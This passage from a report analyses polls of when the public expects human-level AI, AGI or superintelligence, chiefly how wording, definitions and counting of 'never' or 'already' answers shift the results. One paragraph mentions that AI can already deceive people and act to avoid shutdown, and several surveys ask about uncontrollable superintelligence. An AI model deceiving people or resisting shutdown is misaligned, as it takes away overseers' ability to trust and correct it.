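Some people may also say "50%" when they mean they have no idea. A respondent who did this in 2018 for the 2028 question would have counted as expecting high-level machine intelligence very soon. Respondents can't answer this way when a question asks for a year. Walsh's non-experts gave a median date of 2039, later than the 2026 from Zhang and Dafoe's sample. That would fit this explanation, but the non-experts' date was still 22 years earlier than that of Walsh's experts.

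The public panel's near-term and long-term forecasts seem inconsistent. When the survey opened, the longest software task that a model completed 80% of the time was 1.5 hours long, and the institute gave panellists background figures of this kind. The public expected that length to double to 3 hours by the end of 2026, close to the experts' forecast of 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes less than one and a half further doublings, but the public's median date for 8 hours was more than ten years later.

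These medians come from separate questions, so no one person necessarily held both views. The public's forecast for the next few months was sensible, but its long-range forecast implied that progress would almost stop. People who don't know how fast a measurement has been growing may treat the current figure as roughly normal. When a question gives no measurement, as in 2018, they have to rely on a general impression of how clever computers are becoming, which may go well beyond what the evidence supports. This explanation seems to fit more of the results than the others do. Asking the same public panel for an AGI date would help to test it. If they put AGI before or soon after 2037, the wording of the questions would explain most of the puzzle. If they put it long afterwards, the difference between the samples would matter more.

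### The forecasts so far

On 8 May 2026, while the institute's survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. The model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of up to 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was not far below the other two medians.

Experts have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from experts and superforecasters on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The institute reports that experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. One such miss doesn't prove that either group forecasts badly in general, but it is a reason not to assume that expert dates are right and that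 the public is wrong when it disagrees.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from seconds in 2023. The paper doesn't show that any model has reached 80% success on eight-hour tasks, and it reports that GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems OpenAI's experienced researchers can solve. But the public panel's date of 2037 already looks much too late.

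Company figures are consistent with this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that by November Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company was adding to its products and systems. It also cites OpenAI's figure of 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Both companies are describing how they use their own products, and neither figure shows how much of the work people had to correct.

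The 2018 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence, as Zhang and Dafoe defined it, an even chance of existing by 2026. It does not exist yet, but that doesn't refute a 50% forecast, and 2028, for which they gave a 54% chance, is still two years away. Their forecast covered much more than writing software, since the definition also includes physical work.

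## Other American surveys, 2021 to 2026

In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within about eight years. Two later surveys found that Americans expected advanced AI sooner. In 2023 the median guess was that AGI was two years away, and in 2025 about half of respondents expected AI at the level of a skilled expert within two years. The 2023 researchers didn't define AGI for respondents, while the 2025 pollsters gave people long descriptions to read first.

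### Two years to AGI

The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to animals and AI, began its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in 2021. The main survey is about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences such as happiness and suffering. Questions about AGI came in a one-off supplement, which *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes in detail.

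The researchers surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. The respondents came from several online panels, including Ipsos's iSay, which people join as volunteers, unlike the company's randomly recruited KnowledgePanel. The sample was already close to the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income, so it needed little weighting. By their calculation, it was as informative as an equally weighted sample of 1,082 people. To check attention, they included an item asking people to tick "Agree" if they had read it. They also put invented names, such as Talos Systems, in a list of AI companies and systems to catch people who claimed to have heard of everything.

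For the arrival questions, respondents guessed how many years it would be until someone created the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), the first human-level AI and the first artificial superintelligence. They gave a number instead of choosing a period. The median guesses were two years for AGI and five years for each of the other two.

Pauketat and colleagues excluded people who answered "never" from these medians, which makes the dates earlier than they would be for the whole sample. In Public First's poll that March, 9% said there would never be an AI as smart as a human. If the share was similar here, the whole-sample median would be 55% of the way through the remaining answers, ordered from earliest to latest, instead of halfway, and would probably be the same or only slightly later. If 30% had said "never", it would be 71% of the way through and could easily be ten or more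 years later. The correction may be larger for superintelligence than for human-level AI, because Public First found a year later that more people ruled out the more powerful system.

The placement of the questions may also have affected the answers, because they came after a block that included statements about AI causing human extinction and about banning AI smarter than humans. People who have just considered banning a technology may be more inclined to think it is close. The researchers repeated three questions the polling company YouGov asked in April 2023, including ones about extinction and a six-month pause in development, and found slightly more concern and support than YouGov had. The block of risk questions could explain the difference, but so could the different sample or the few months between the surveys.

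### Why AGI came before human-level AI

Most writers treat AGI and human-level AI as near synonyms, so a three-year gap between their expected dates is odd. It is even odder that superintelligence, which should be much harder to build, has the same expected date as human-level AI.

Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* suggests that the median adult expects AI to become general first, and to reach human-level and then superhuman ability soon afterwards. That view is coherent, since an AI could attempt almost anything while doing most of it badly. But this interpretation depends on respondents making a distinction that specialists often fail to make, and the researchers deliberately left all three terms undefined so that people would rely on their own understanding.

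A simpler explanation is that the words suggested different standards. "General" is an undemanding word in everyday English, and by mid-2023 ChatGPT could already write letters, computer code and recipes. "Human-level" suggests a comparison with people, and in Public First's poll many respondents thought a machine would need emotions to equal people. Some may also have confused artificial general intelligence with generative AI, the usual name for systems such as ChatGPT.

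The identical dates for human-level AI and superintelligence are easier to explain. People asked to guess a number of years tend to choose round numbers. If enough of them choose five, both medians can be five even when many respondents expect superintelligence to come later than human-level AI. Respondents may also have seen no reason why computers would stop improving at the human level.

People who follow AI closely also give different dates for different definitions. The Sentience Institute compared its results with those of Metaculus, a website where users forecast future events. In December 2023, Metaculus users expected AGI in August 2032 and a weaker version in 2026. That gap of about six years is twice the gap between the public's dates for AGI and human-level AI.

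Two years after the survey was mid-2025. The question didn't define AGI, so nobody can say whether the median respondent was right.

### What the same people wanted, and the later waves

The respondents mostly did not welcome this early arrival. In the supplement, 49% thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought its pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow, and 19% were uncertain. Of those with an opinion, 63% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans. Of all respondents, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

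Another pair of answers is a reason to treat these percentages with caution. The questionnaire included statements for and against government regulation that slows AI development. Support was 71%, but 37% agreed with the opposing statement, for a total of 108%. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, so the 71% figure probably overstates how many had a settled preference for slower development.

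*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two samples from the next wave of the main survey, conducted in November and December 2024. One again had 1,099 adults from Ipsos and other panels, and the other had 1,510 from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid volunteers. The wave's forecasting questions were about sentient AI and the welfare of AIs, so they can't be used to update the two-year figure for AGI.

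The comparison is still useful for judging polls about human-level AI, because the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Prolific's respondents had more experience of AI, and 64% had held a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. But only 11% of Prolific's respondents believed that sentient AI already existed, compared with 17% of the Ipsos sample. If familiarity makes people less likely to think AI is already sentient, it might also make them less likely to choose "already" when asked about human-level AI. Public First's finding that graduates chose "already" less often than other people is consistent with this. Neither result shows that experience was the cause, and the AIMS researchers found no set of measured traits that reliably explained the differences between their samples.

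The AIMS data provide some evidence of a trend in what people want. Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. By contrast, the share who believed that some existing AI was sentient was about the same in mid-2023 as in 2021, although ChatGPT had appeared in between. The *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave in 2025, with a new supplement, but gives no results from it.

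### Expert-level AI within two years

In autumn 2025, 49% of American adults thought companies would develop expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI and other powerful technologies, commissioned the survey from a polling firm, which published the details in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

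The firm interviewed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October, reaching them by text message and through a panel. It says it selected all of them at random but does not describe the lists it drew them from, so it is unclear whether this was a probability sample. Its 2.2-point margin of error is what the formula for a simple random sample gives for 2,000 people, with no allowance for weighting.

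Respondents first read a description of each kind of AI. Expert-level AI would pursue complex goals independently and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Examples included doing scientific research from start to finish, diagnosing patients, running a company's strategy for years and learning entirely new skills. Superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The survey therefore defined what people were predicting much more clearly than the AIMS supplement did.

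The descriptions also contained information that bears on the date. Respondents read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks because expert-level systems could speed up their own improvement. The descriptions gave balanced coverage to advocates and critics of building such systems. On timing, however, they gave only reasons to expect the systems soon and did not mention researchers who think they are decades away.

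Bryson Gillette reports that few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, even though they had just read that many researchers expected this. The effect of naming the companies is harder to judge. Most people would already have believed that Google was working on AI, but respondents with no date in mind may have taken the list as a sign that the work was nearly finished. Giving half the sample the definitions without the news about companies and researchers would have measured the effect of that news.

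Respondents could choose "already exists", one of several periods from 1–2 years to more than 20, "never" or "not sure". It is unclear from the institute's announcement whether the 49% for expert-level AI includes people who chose "already exists". It probably does, as Public First's totals do. If it doesn't, nearly half of the sample chose "1–2 years" alone, and the share expecting expert-level AI to exist by late 2027 was above 49%. That would be a huge change from March 2023, when only 14% of Public First's respondents chose the rest of the 2020s.

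The share of people who thought such AI already existed is harder to guess. Public First's 28% may be too high, because this survey's definition was so demanding. In another question, many respondents recognised that current AI could not run a successful company, which gave them a reason not to say that expert-level AI already existed.

The institute introduces the 49% by saying that a majority expect expert-level AI imminently, which is not quite what 49% means.

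### The answers on regulation

More respondents wanted to delay or prevent advanced AI than expected it within two years. According to the announcement, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed it, while 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. On expert-level AI, 17% said nobody should ever develop it and another 40% wanted to wait until it was proven safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 64% gave one of those two answers, including 30% who said never. Only 5% wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible.

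Most respondents (83%) also said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while 66% said that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

Support for particular methods of regulation was less consistent. Roughly 73% wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release, about as many as wanted heavy regulation in general. Regulating AI like software was the next most popular approach, ahead of the pause, so at least 64% supported it. Over a third must therefore have supported both approaches, even though governments regulate software far more lightly than medicine. The survey is good evidence that people want some strong oversight, but weaker evidence about which kind.

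Bryson Gillette also scored people on 16 questions about what AI can currently do. Among the top scorers, 86% thought companies would develop expert-level AI, compared with 59% of the lowest scorers. Top scorers were also more likely to oppose continued development under current conditions (71% compared with 45%). By contrast, 46% of people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development.

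The choice of test questions may explain part of the link between knowledge and caution, however. The test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and that it can already act to avoid being shut down. Both claims have some basis in experiments, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to have heard of them.

The institute led the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4, and in its announcement it calls the public's preference for strong, independent oversight a "clear mandate" for caution. This advocacy is a good reason to read the survey questions closely, though it does not make the percentages wrong.

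It also described the survey as, to its knowledge, the first large public one specifically about American attitudes to developing AGI and superintelligence. That is hard to accept, because earlier surveys had asked about the subject. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans whether they supported developing high-level machine intelligence. In 2023 Pauketat and colleagues asked 1,099 about banning AGI smarter than humans, and Public First's 2024 poll asked whether trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. The claim holds only if "specifically" means that the whole questionnaire was about such systems, since the earlier surveys also covered other subjects.

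### The same people, four months apart

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults from a probability-based panel in February and March 2026, and 1,320 in June and July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The survey did not ask when human-level AI would arrive. Because 1,241 people answered both times, the results show how much individuals change their minds about AI's future.

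In the spring, 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years and 17% expected a positive one. In the summer, the figures were 39% and 18%, and both changes could be due to chance. Another 35% in the summer expected good and bad effects to be equal. They may have expected large effects of both kinds, so the answers cannot be turned into a forecast of how capable AI will be.

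The correlation between a person's two answers about the ten-year impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another. Many people therefore changed their answers within four months, but the changes largely cancelled out, so the totals stayed stable. These changes don't by themselves show that people had no real opinion, because the correlation for how often they had used AI in the past month was almost the same, at 0.66. Views of AI's future seem to be about as stable as people's reports of their own recent use.

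Reported use of AI fell between the two rounds. The share using it almost every day dropped from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Expectations of its impact hardly changed. Public First had found that use rose between 2023 and 2024, also with no change in expectations. Within a single survey, however, opinion varied with use. In the summer, 29% of heavy users had positive expectations and 29% had negative ones, while non-users were six times as likely to be negative as positive. Perhaps people who like AI use it more, which would explain why opinion differs between groups but hardly changes when use does.

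In the spring, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68% said so in the summer. The Future of Life Institute quotes an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll in which 69% said the government was not doing enough. These three figures show no sign of a trend, though they couldn't establish one because the wording differs. In the spring wave, 52% wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to lead, and 33% were not sure.

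The only large change was in opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area, which rose from 49% to 61% over four months. The increase was slightly greater among the people who answered both times. This shows that the survey could detect a large change in opinion over that period.

### Whether the expected date has moved

Few polls have asked comparable questions about AI over a long period, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out. One exception is a question about robots that YouGov asked 11 times between January 2021 and December 2025, roughly every six months, surveying just over 1,000 American adults each time. Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) gives the question's wording and dates.

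Respondents choose the statement they most agree with: most robots are already more intelligent than humans, robots will be able to become more intelligent than humans in the future, or they never will, with "none of these" and "don't know" as further options. With samples of this size, a change between two waves must exceed about 4 points to be distinguishable from chance, although a smaller change would be detectable if it built up steadily over several years.

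However, although the tracker can show a change in how many people rule out machine superiority, it cannot show whether the expected date has moved. Someone who thought in 2021 that machines would overtake people in 2090, and who now expects it next year, would choose the same statement both times. The first statement is also a poor measure of belief that human-level AI has arrived. It is about *most robots*, which include vacuum cleaners and factory arms, so a person who thinks ChatGPT is cleverer than any human could still reject it.

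Each pollster asked a different question about when the AI would arrive. The table converts the answers to four of these questions into the year by which respondents gave the AI an even chance of existing, or by which about half of them expected it to exist.

| When asked | The AI in question | Whose answers count | Approximate year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Does almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human | Everyone, as an average of probabilities | 2026 |
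| March 2023 | As smart as a human | Everyone except "don't know" | 2029 |
| May–July 2023 | Human-level, with no definition | Everyone except "never" | 2028 |
| September–October 2025 | Performs as well as skilled experts, independently | Everyone | 2027 |

The public's dates for human-level AI stayed surprisingly close together, between 2026 and 2029, over seven years in which AI changed enormously. The expected wait therefore shrank from about eight years to two. By contrast, AI researchers moved their date 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. The public may have settled on a date early and kept to it.

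That conclusion needs a good deal of caution, because the figures were produced in such different ways that the four similar years could be a coincidence. The 2018 figure comes from probabilities and the others from people's best guesses. Two of the dates leave out some respondents, and at least one counts people who think the AI already exists. The question that asked about AGI without defining it gave 2025, which would break the pattern if it were in the table.

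Repeating one of these questions word for word in the next few years should show whether people meant the dates they gave. Those who still expect human-level AI in the late 2020s will soon have to say that it exists or choose a later date. Public First's question would be the best one to repeat, because it offers "already happened" as an answer and 28% chose that answer both times it was asked. A sharp rise in that share by 2029 would suggest that people had meant their dates. If it stays near 28% while other respondents move to the 2030s and 2040s, people who answered "in a few years" probably weren't making much of a forecast.

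## Sweden and other countries: where most people doubt it

Public First found that 55% of Americans expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s. But in a Swedish survey later in 2024, most people said AI would never be able to do every job as well as humans, and only 28.4% thought it ever would be (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025, *When Will AI Transform Society?*).

### A yes-or-no question before the date

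The three sociologists, from Umeå University, invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to complete a survey online. They sent several reminders, then mailed a paper questionnaire to those who had not replied. Between 24 June and 21 October 2024, 1,026 people completed the survey, a response rate of 25.4%.

Unlike an opt-in panel, this method can reach people who never fill in web surveys. But three-quarters of those invited did not take part, and the researchers describe no weighting to correct for this. People interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. Still, about 57% of those who didn't reply would have had to expect AI to do all jobs for the share among everyone invited to reach half. That is twice the share among those who did reply.

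The survey first asked respondents whether they thought AI would one day produce a computer or robot able to do "all types of jobs" as well as a person. Only those who said yes went on to choose when this would happen, from six periods ranging from less than a year to more than 20 years. They could not answer "not sure" or say that such machines already existed. The survey asked about five other outcomes in the same way, and the table shows three of them beside the question about jobs.

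| Expected date (% of those answering) | AI does all jobs as well as humans | Uncontrollable superintelligence | Major rise in unemployment | Major medical breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1–5 years | 4.1 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 20.9 |
| 6–10 years | 8.3 | 6.4 | 18.8 | 35.2 |
| 11–15 years | 6.7 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 15.2 |
| 16–20 years | 3.1 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
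| More than 20 years | 5.4 | 10.8 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Never | 71.6 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 17.4 |

The researchers used "never" to label people who said AI would not lead to the outcome. They included these people when calculating the percentages for each period because they regarded "never" as a legitimate view about timing, not a missing answer. They also thought that leaving it out would make the outcomes hard to compare, since far more people expected medical breakthroughs than anything else. The percentages do leave out 88 people who gave no usable answer about jobs. Even if all 88 had expected AI to do every job, the share expecting this would have been only about 35%.

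In their abstract, Fors Connolly and colleagues say that respondents put human-level AI more than 20 years away, but their table doesn't support this. Only 5.4% of respondents chose that period, about a fifth of those who expected human-level AI. Among those who expected it, the median answer was 11–15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039, and the most common was 6–10 years. The abstract's description fits superintelligence better, since "more than 20 years" was the most common date for that. If "never" counts as an answer, the median respondent gave no date for human-level AI.

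Only part of the difference between the Swedish and American dates comes from how researchers counted "never" answers. The AIMS researchers excluded them when they calculated that the median American expected human-level AI in five years. With those answers also excluded, the Swedish median is still at least twice as far away.

### More people expected superintelligence

More respondents expected superintelligent machines that humans could not control (33.9%) than expected machines able to do all jobs (28.4%). These answers seem inconsistent, because a machine far cleverer than any human should be able to do a human's job. At least 16% of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence must have said that AI would not be able to do all jobs.

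The two answers do not strictly contradict each other. A computer could outthink every human and still be unable to cut hair or lift a patient out of bed, and "all types of jobs" includes both. Some respondents may also have felt that a priest or a therapist has to be human to do the job well. A superintelligence could presumably design robots for the manual work, but few respondents would consider that when answering a questionnaire.

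The idea of losing control to AI is also already familiar. In a June 2026 Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, many respondents named scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety (GZERO Media, 2026). The Swedish questionnaire did not define superintelligence, so people who were worried about AI could say yes without thinking about which abilities it would need. The answers to the two questions are therefore poor evidence that respondents had a considered view of how AI will develop.

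The dates people gave are more consistent. Among respondents, 13.1% expected AI to do all jobs within ten years, and 9.5% expected uncontrollable superintelligence in that time. The correlation between people's dates for the two was 0.70, the highest for any pair of outcomes in the survey. Respondents who expected both apparently saw them as connected, and the odd result comes from the yes-or-no question.

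### Optimists, ambivalents and sceptics

Fors Connolly and colleagues also sorted respondents into groups using latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for people with similar patterns of answers. They settled on three groups:

- Optimists (46.7%) nearly all expected medical breakthroughs, and 60% expected much better living standards. Only 21% expected mass unemployment and 11% uncontrollable superintelligence.
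- Ambivalents (42.2%) mostly expected medical breakthroughs too (81%), but about two-thirds or more expected each of the three harms: mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence.
- Sceptics (11.2%) expected little of anything. A third of them expected medical breakthroughs, and none expected much better living standards.

Education was the strongest predictor of group membership. People with at least some post-secondary education had 2.56 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, compared with people who had less. High self-rated knowledge of AI had a similar effect, with odds 2.78 times as high. Men were more likely than women to be ambivalent rather than optimistic, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found men more hopeful about AI. Age had no significant effect overall.

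The researchers left the question about jobs out of this analysis because they considered human-level AI neither good nor bad in itself. The groups therefore don't show who expects human-level AI, and the 11% called sceptics are not the same group as the 72% who said AI would never do all jobs. Many of that 72% must have been optimists, who expected AI to improve medicine and raise living standards but still leave some jobs to people.

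None of the traits the researchers measured predicted when people expected AI to be able to do all jobs. Education, gender, age and self-rated knowledge correlated only weakly with the date, and none of the correlations were statistically significant. But only about 266 people gave a date, so the survey could have missed a modest effect.

### Britain in 2026

The Policy Institute at King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,000 people in the United Kingdom aged 16 and over. The survey has questions about what AI will do to jobs in the next three to five years, but none about when human-level AI will arrive, so it can't update Public First's British figure of 47% from two years earlier.

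When asked whether AI would eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, 56% of respondents said this was fairly or very likely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said in 2025 that this could happen. But when asked what proportion of entry-level roles AI would replace within three years, only 15% chose a figure above half. The second question covered a shorter period and included manual work, which explains some of the difference. It is also easier to agree that a dramatic outcome is "fairly likely" than to choose it from a range.

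The survey also asked 1,215 workers how much of their daily work AI could already do at least as well as they could. Only 7% said all or most of it, while 48% said very little or none. This was the survey's closest question to whether human-level AI already exists, and the 7% is far below the 20% who told Public First in 2024 that AI as smart as a human had already been developed. People may judge AI more strictly when they compare it with work they know well.

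Only 5% of respondents named skilled manual workers, such as plumbers and builders, among the groups most at risk from AI, and 54% said young people should put vocational careers ahead of university because those careers offer better protection from AI. Many of these respondents would probably have said no to the Swedish question about all types of jobs, even while expecting AI to transform office work.

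### Many countries, few dates

The large international surveys that include China, India, Japan and members of the European Union mostly measure attitudes. The 2025 Ipsos AI Monitor, as summarised by Stanford HAI, surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, including Sweden. More than 80% of respondents in China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand expected products and services using AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years. The question includes a timeframe, but it doesn't measure when people expect human-level AI, because less capable technology can also change daily life profoundly, as smartphones did.

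Across the 30 countries in the Ipsos survey, 56% said AI was not likely to replace their current job within five years, the same share as in 2024. The 2026 edition covers 32 countries. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) says that attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about trust in AI and its use at work. In India and China, more than 80% of employees said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. Heavy use might affect when people expect human-level AI, but the published results don't report when respondents expect it.

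Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers people's awareness of AI in 25 countries, their concern or excitement about it, and their trust in governments to regulate it. Overall, Pew found more concern than excitement. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence (GPO-AI)* (2024) covers 21 countries and focuses on subjects such as job loss, deepfakes and state regulation. Public First's 2026 poll included Britain, France, Germany, Poland, India and Japan, and the results GZERO Media reports from it are also about attitudes.

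Indians were among the most hopeful respondents in that poll and Americans among the most pessimistic, but those attitudes don't show which group expects human-level AI sooner. Data on when people expect it are scarce, partly because there has been little research. In a 2025 review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues say that surveys of AI opinion starkly underrepresent the Global South.

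### Country, wording or sample

About 20% of the Swedish respondents expected AI to be able to do all jobs by 2039, while 55% of Americans expected AI as smart as a human by then. The American figure includes 28% who thought such AI already existed. The other 27% expected it between the poll and 2039, a share much closer to the Swedish 20%. Hardly anyone in 2024 could have thought AI was already able to do every job, so the Swedish wording alone would have removed most of the "already" answers in the American poll.

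The surveys differ much more in the share of people who ruled out human-level AI. In Public First's 2023 poll, 9% of Americans chose "never" and 17% chose "don't know". The Swedish survey first asked whether human-level AI would happen at all, and it had no option for people who were unsure. Many people choose such an option when they have one. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 38% of Americans were not sure whether AI could ever be sentient. Some of the Swedish "never" answers probably mean "I doubt it" or "not for a very long time".

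An older American survey used wording closer to the Swedish question. According to a summary by AI Impacts, the Brookings Institution asked 2,021 people in 2018 how likely robots were to take over most human activities within 30 years. Only 19% said "very likely", while 33% said "somewhat likely", 23% said "not very likely" and 25% were not sure. On a yes-or-no question, the share answering yes could have been anywhere from about a fifth to half or more, depending on how the less certain people answered. The Swedish figure of 28% is within that range, although it refers to all jobs rather than most activities.

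However, a demanding definition does not always produce late dates. The 2018 American respondents in *High-level machine intelligence* read a definition that covered almost all economically relevant tasks, and their median estimate was a 70% chance by 2038. They gave probabilities instead of answering yes or no, and they judged tasks, while the Swedes judged whole jobs. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that asking about jobs made their respondents more sceptical, because AI researchers also give far later dates for occupations than for tasks.

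Differences between the samples explain less of the gap. About a third of the Swedish respondents were 65 or older, but even among Americans that age, 46% expected in 2023 that human-level AI would arrive before 2040. The paper questionnaire may have reached more people with little experience of AI, but it is unclear which way that would push the result, since Americans without degrees were more likely than graduates to say human-level AI already existed.

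National differences may also matter, but the best comparison suggests they are fairly small. When Public First asked the British and the Americans the same question in 2024, the totals differed by 8 points, while Sweden and the United States differ by 35. Swedes could be much more doubtful than the British, but Fors Connolly and colleagues chose Sweden partly because Swedes tend to adopt new technology early.

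Wording and format therefore seem the most likely explanation for most of the gap, and Americans may hold their views no more firmly than Swedes do. AI Impacts considers the American estimate of about five years to human-level AI misleading, because people who answer open-ended questions don't seem to expect AI to transform the world soon. Many Americans who gave early dates might also have said no if asked whether AI would ever do every job.

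## Why surveys of the same question disagree

Differences in wording and format probably also explain much of the disagreement among the American surveys. No two rows in this table have the same combination of definition, question type and way of counting. The base is the group of people pollsters use to calculate a percentage.

| Survey | Sample | The AI in question | Question type | "Already", "never", "don't know" | Headline result |
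|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, US, 2018 | 2,000 adults, opt-in panel | Does almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human | Fixed date | A high or low percentage stands in for "already" or "never" | Median chance of 54% by 2028 and 70% by 2038 |
| Public First, US and UK, 2023 and 2024 | 2,052 (US) and 2,003 (UK) adults online in 2023 | "As smart as a human", with no definition | Period | "Already" counts towards the total, and the others stay in the base | By the end of the 2030s: US 56%, then 55%; UK 49%, then 47% |
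| AIMS, US, 2023 | 1,099 adults, volunteer panels | "Human-level", with no definition | Number of years | "Already" counts, "never" leaves the base, no "don't know" | Median of 5 years |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden, 2024 | Random sample, 1,026 replies | Does all types of jobs as well as a person | Yes or no, then period | No "already" or "don't know", and "never" stays in the base | 28% say it will happen at all |
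| Future of Life Institute, US, 2025 | 2,000 adults online | Matches skilled experts, independently | Period | "Already" probably counts, and the others stay in the base | 49% within two years |

Surveys found that 55% of Americans but only about 20% of Swedes expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s. Chance can't explain the gap, because the margins of error are only about 2 to 4 points. The passage of time can't explain it either, because the surveys were less than six months apart.

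### One set of answers, several headlines

Suppose a pollster asks 100 people in which period they expect human-level AI. Twenty-five say it already exists, 15 expect it by 2029, 15 in the 2030s and 10 in 2040 or later. Another 12 say never, and 23 don't know. The pollster could report these answers in at least five ways. The table's median counts "never" and "don't know" as later than any date.

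| Who is in the base | Number of people | Share saying by the end of the 2030s | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 55% | The 2030s |
| Everyone except "don't know" | 77 | 71% | By 2029 |
| Everyone except "don't know" and "never" | 65 | 85% | By 2029 |
| Everyone except "already" | 75 | 40% | 2040 or later |
| Only people who gave a future date | 40 | 75% | The 2030s |

Even when the answers stay the same, the choice of base changes the share by up to 45 points and moves the median from this decade to some time after 2039. All five rows are correct. Confusion arises when a newspaper compares the 71% from one poll with the 40% from another, or when a summary leaves out the base.

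Dropping the "don't know" answers also means assuming that the 23 undecided people would split the same way as the other 77. The figure could be as low as 55% if they all doubted that human-level AI was close, or as high as 78% if they all expected it soon.

Public First's American answers from March 2023 behave much like the invented ones. The published 56% becomes about 67% without the "don't know" answers.

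### Different definitions, different dates

A survey's definition can matter even more than its choice of base. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about AI that could perceive and feel things from its own point of view. They recruited the public sample through Prolific, a website for paid study participants.

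In one survey, members of the public chose the earliest year in which an AI would more likely than not have each of eight mental capacities. The choices were 2024, 2034, 2100 or later, and never. For intelligence, defined as being "capable of achieving goals in a wide variety of environments", 59% chose 2024, compared with 5% for emotions. By 2034 the totals were 86% and 24%, a 62-point gap even though the same people chose from the same list of years. While 6% said AI would never have intelligence, 52% said it would never have emotions.

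Public First's respondents had to decide for themselves what "as smart as a human" meant. Those who thought of goals were in effect answering a different question from those who thought of feelings, and a mix of the two groups could easily produce the 28% who said such AI already existed.

Answers also depend on which task people consider. In a YouGov survey, 65% of respondents rated AI at least equal to professionals at translating languages, 53% at creating software, 41% at diagnosing medical conditions, 31% at driving cars and 25% at conducting therapy. Someone who associates "human-level" with translation therefore has more reason to say it has arrived than someone who associates it with therapy.

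Americans make similar distinctions between kinds of thinking. In a July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,110 adult citizens, 44% said AI was better than humans at questions requiring factual knowledge and 18% said it was worse. For questions requiring creativity, 25% said better and 37% said worse. Heavy users of AI rated it more highly on both types of question, and on complex reasoning. Yet graduates, who probably use AI more than other people, were less likely to tell Public First that human-level AI already existed. Perhaps familiarity with AI raises both people's opinion of its abilities and their standard for "human-level", but neither poll tests this.

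### Naming the year or naming the probability

For their main forecast, Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents how likely AI with subjective experience was to exist by 2024, 2034 and 2100 (a fixed-date question), and asked the others by what year the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90% (a fixed-probability question). The forecast isn't about human-level AI, but the comparison shows how the form of a question alone can affect the answers.

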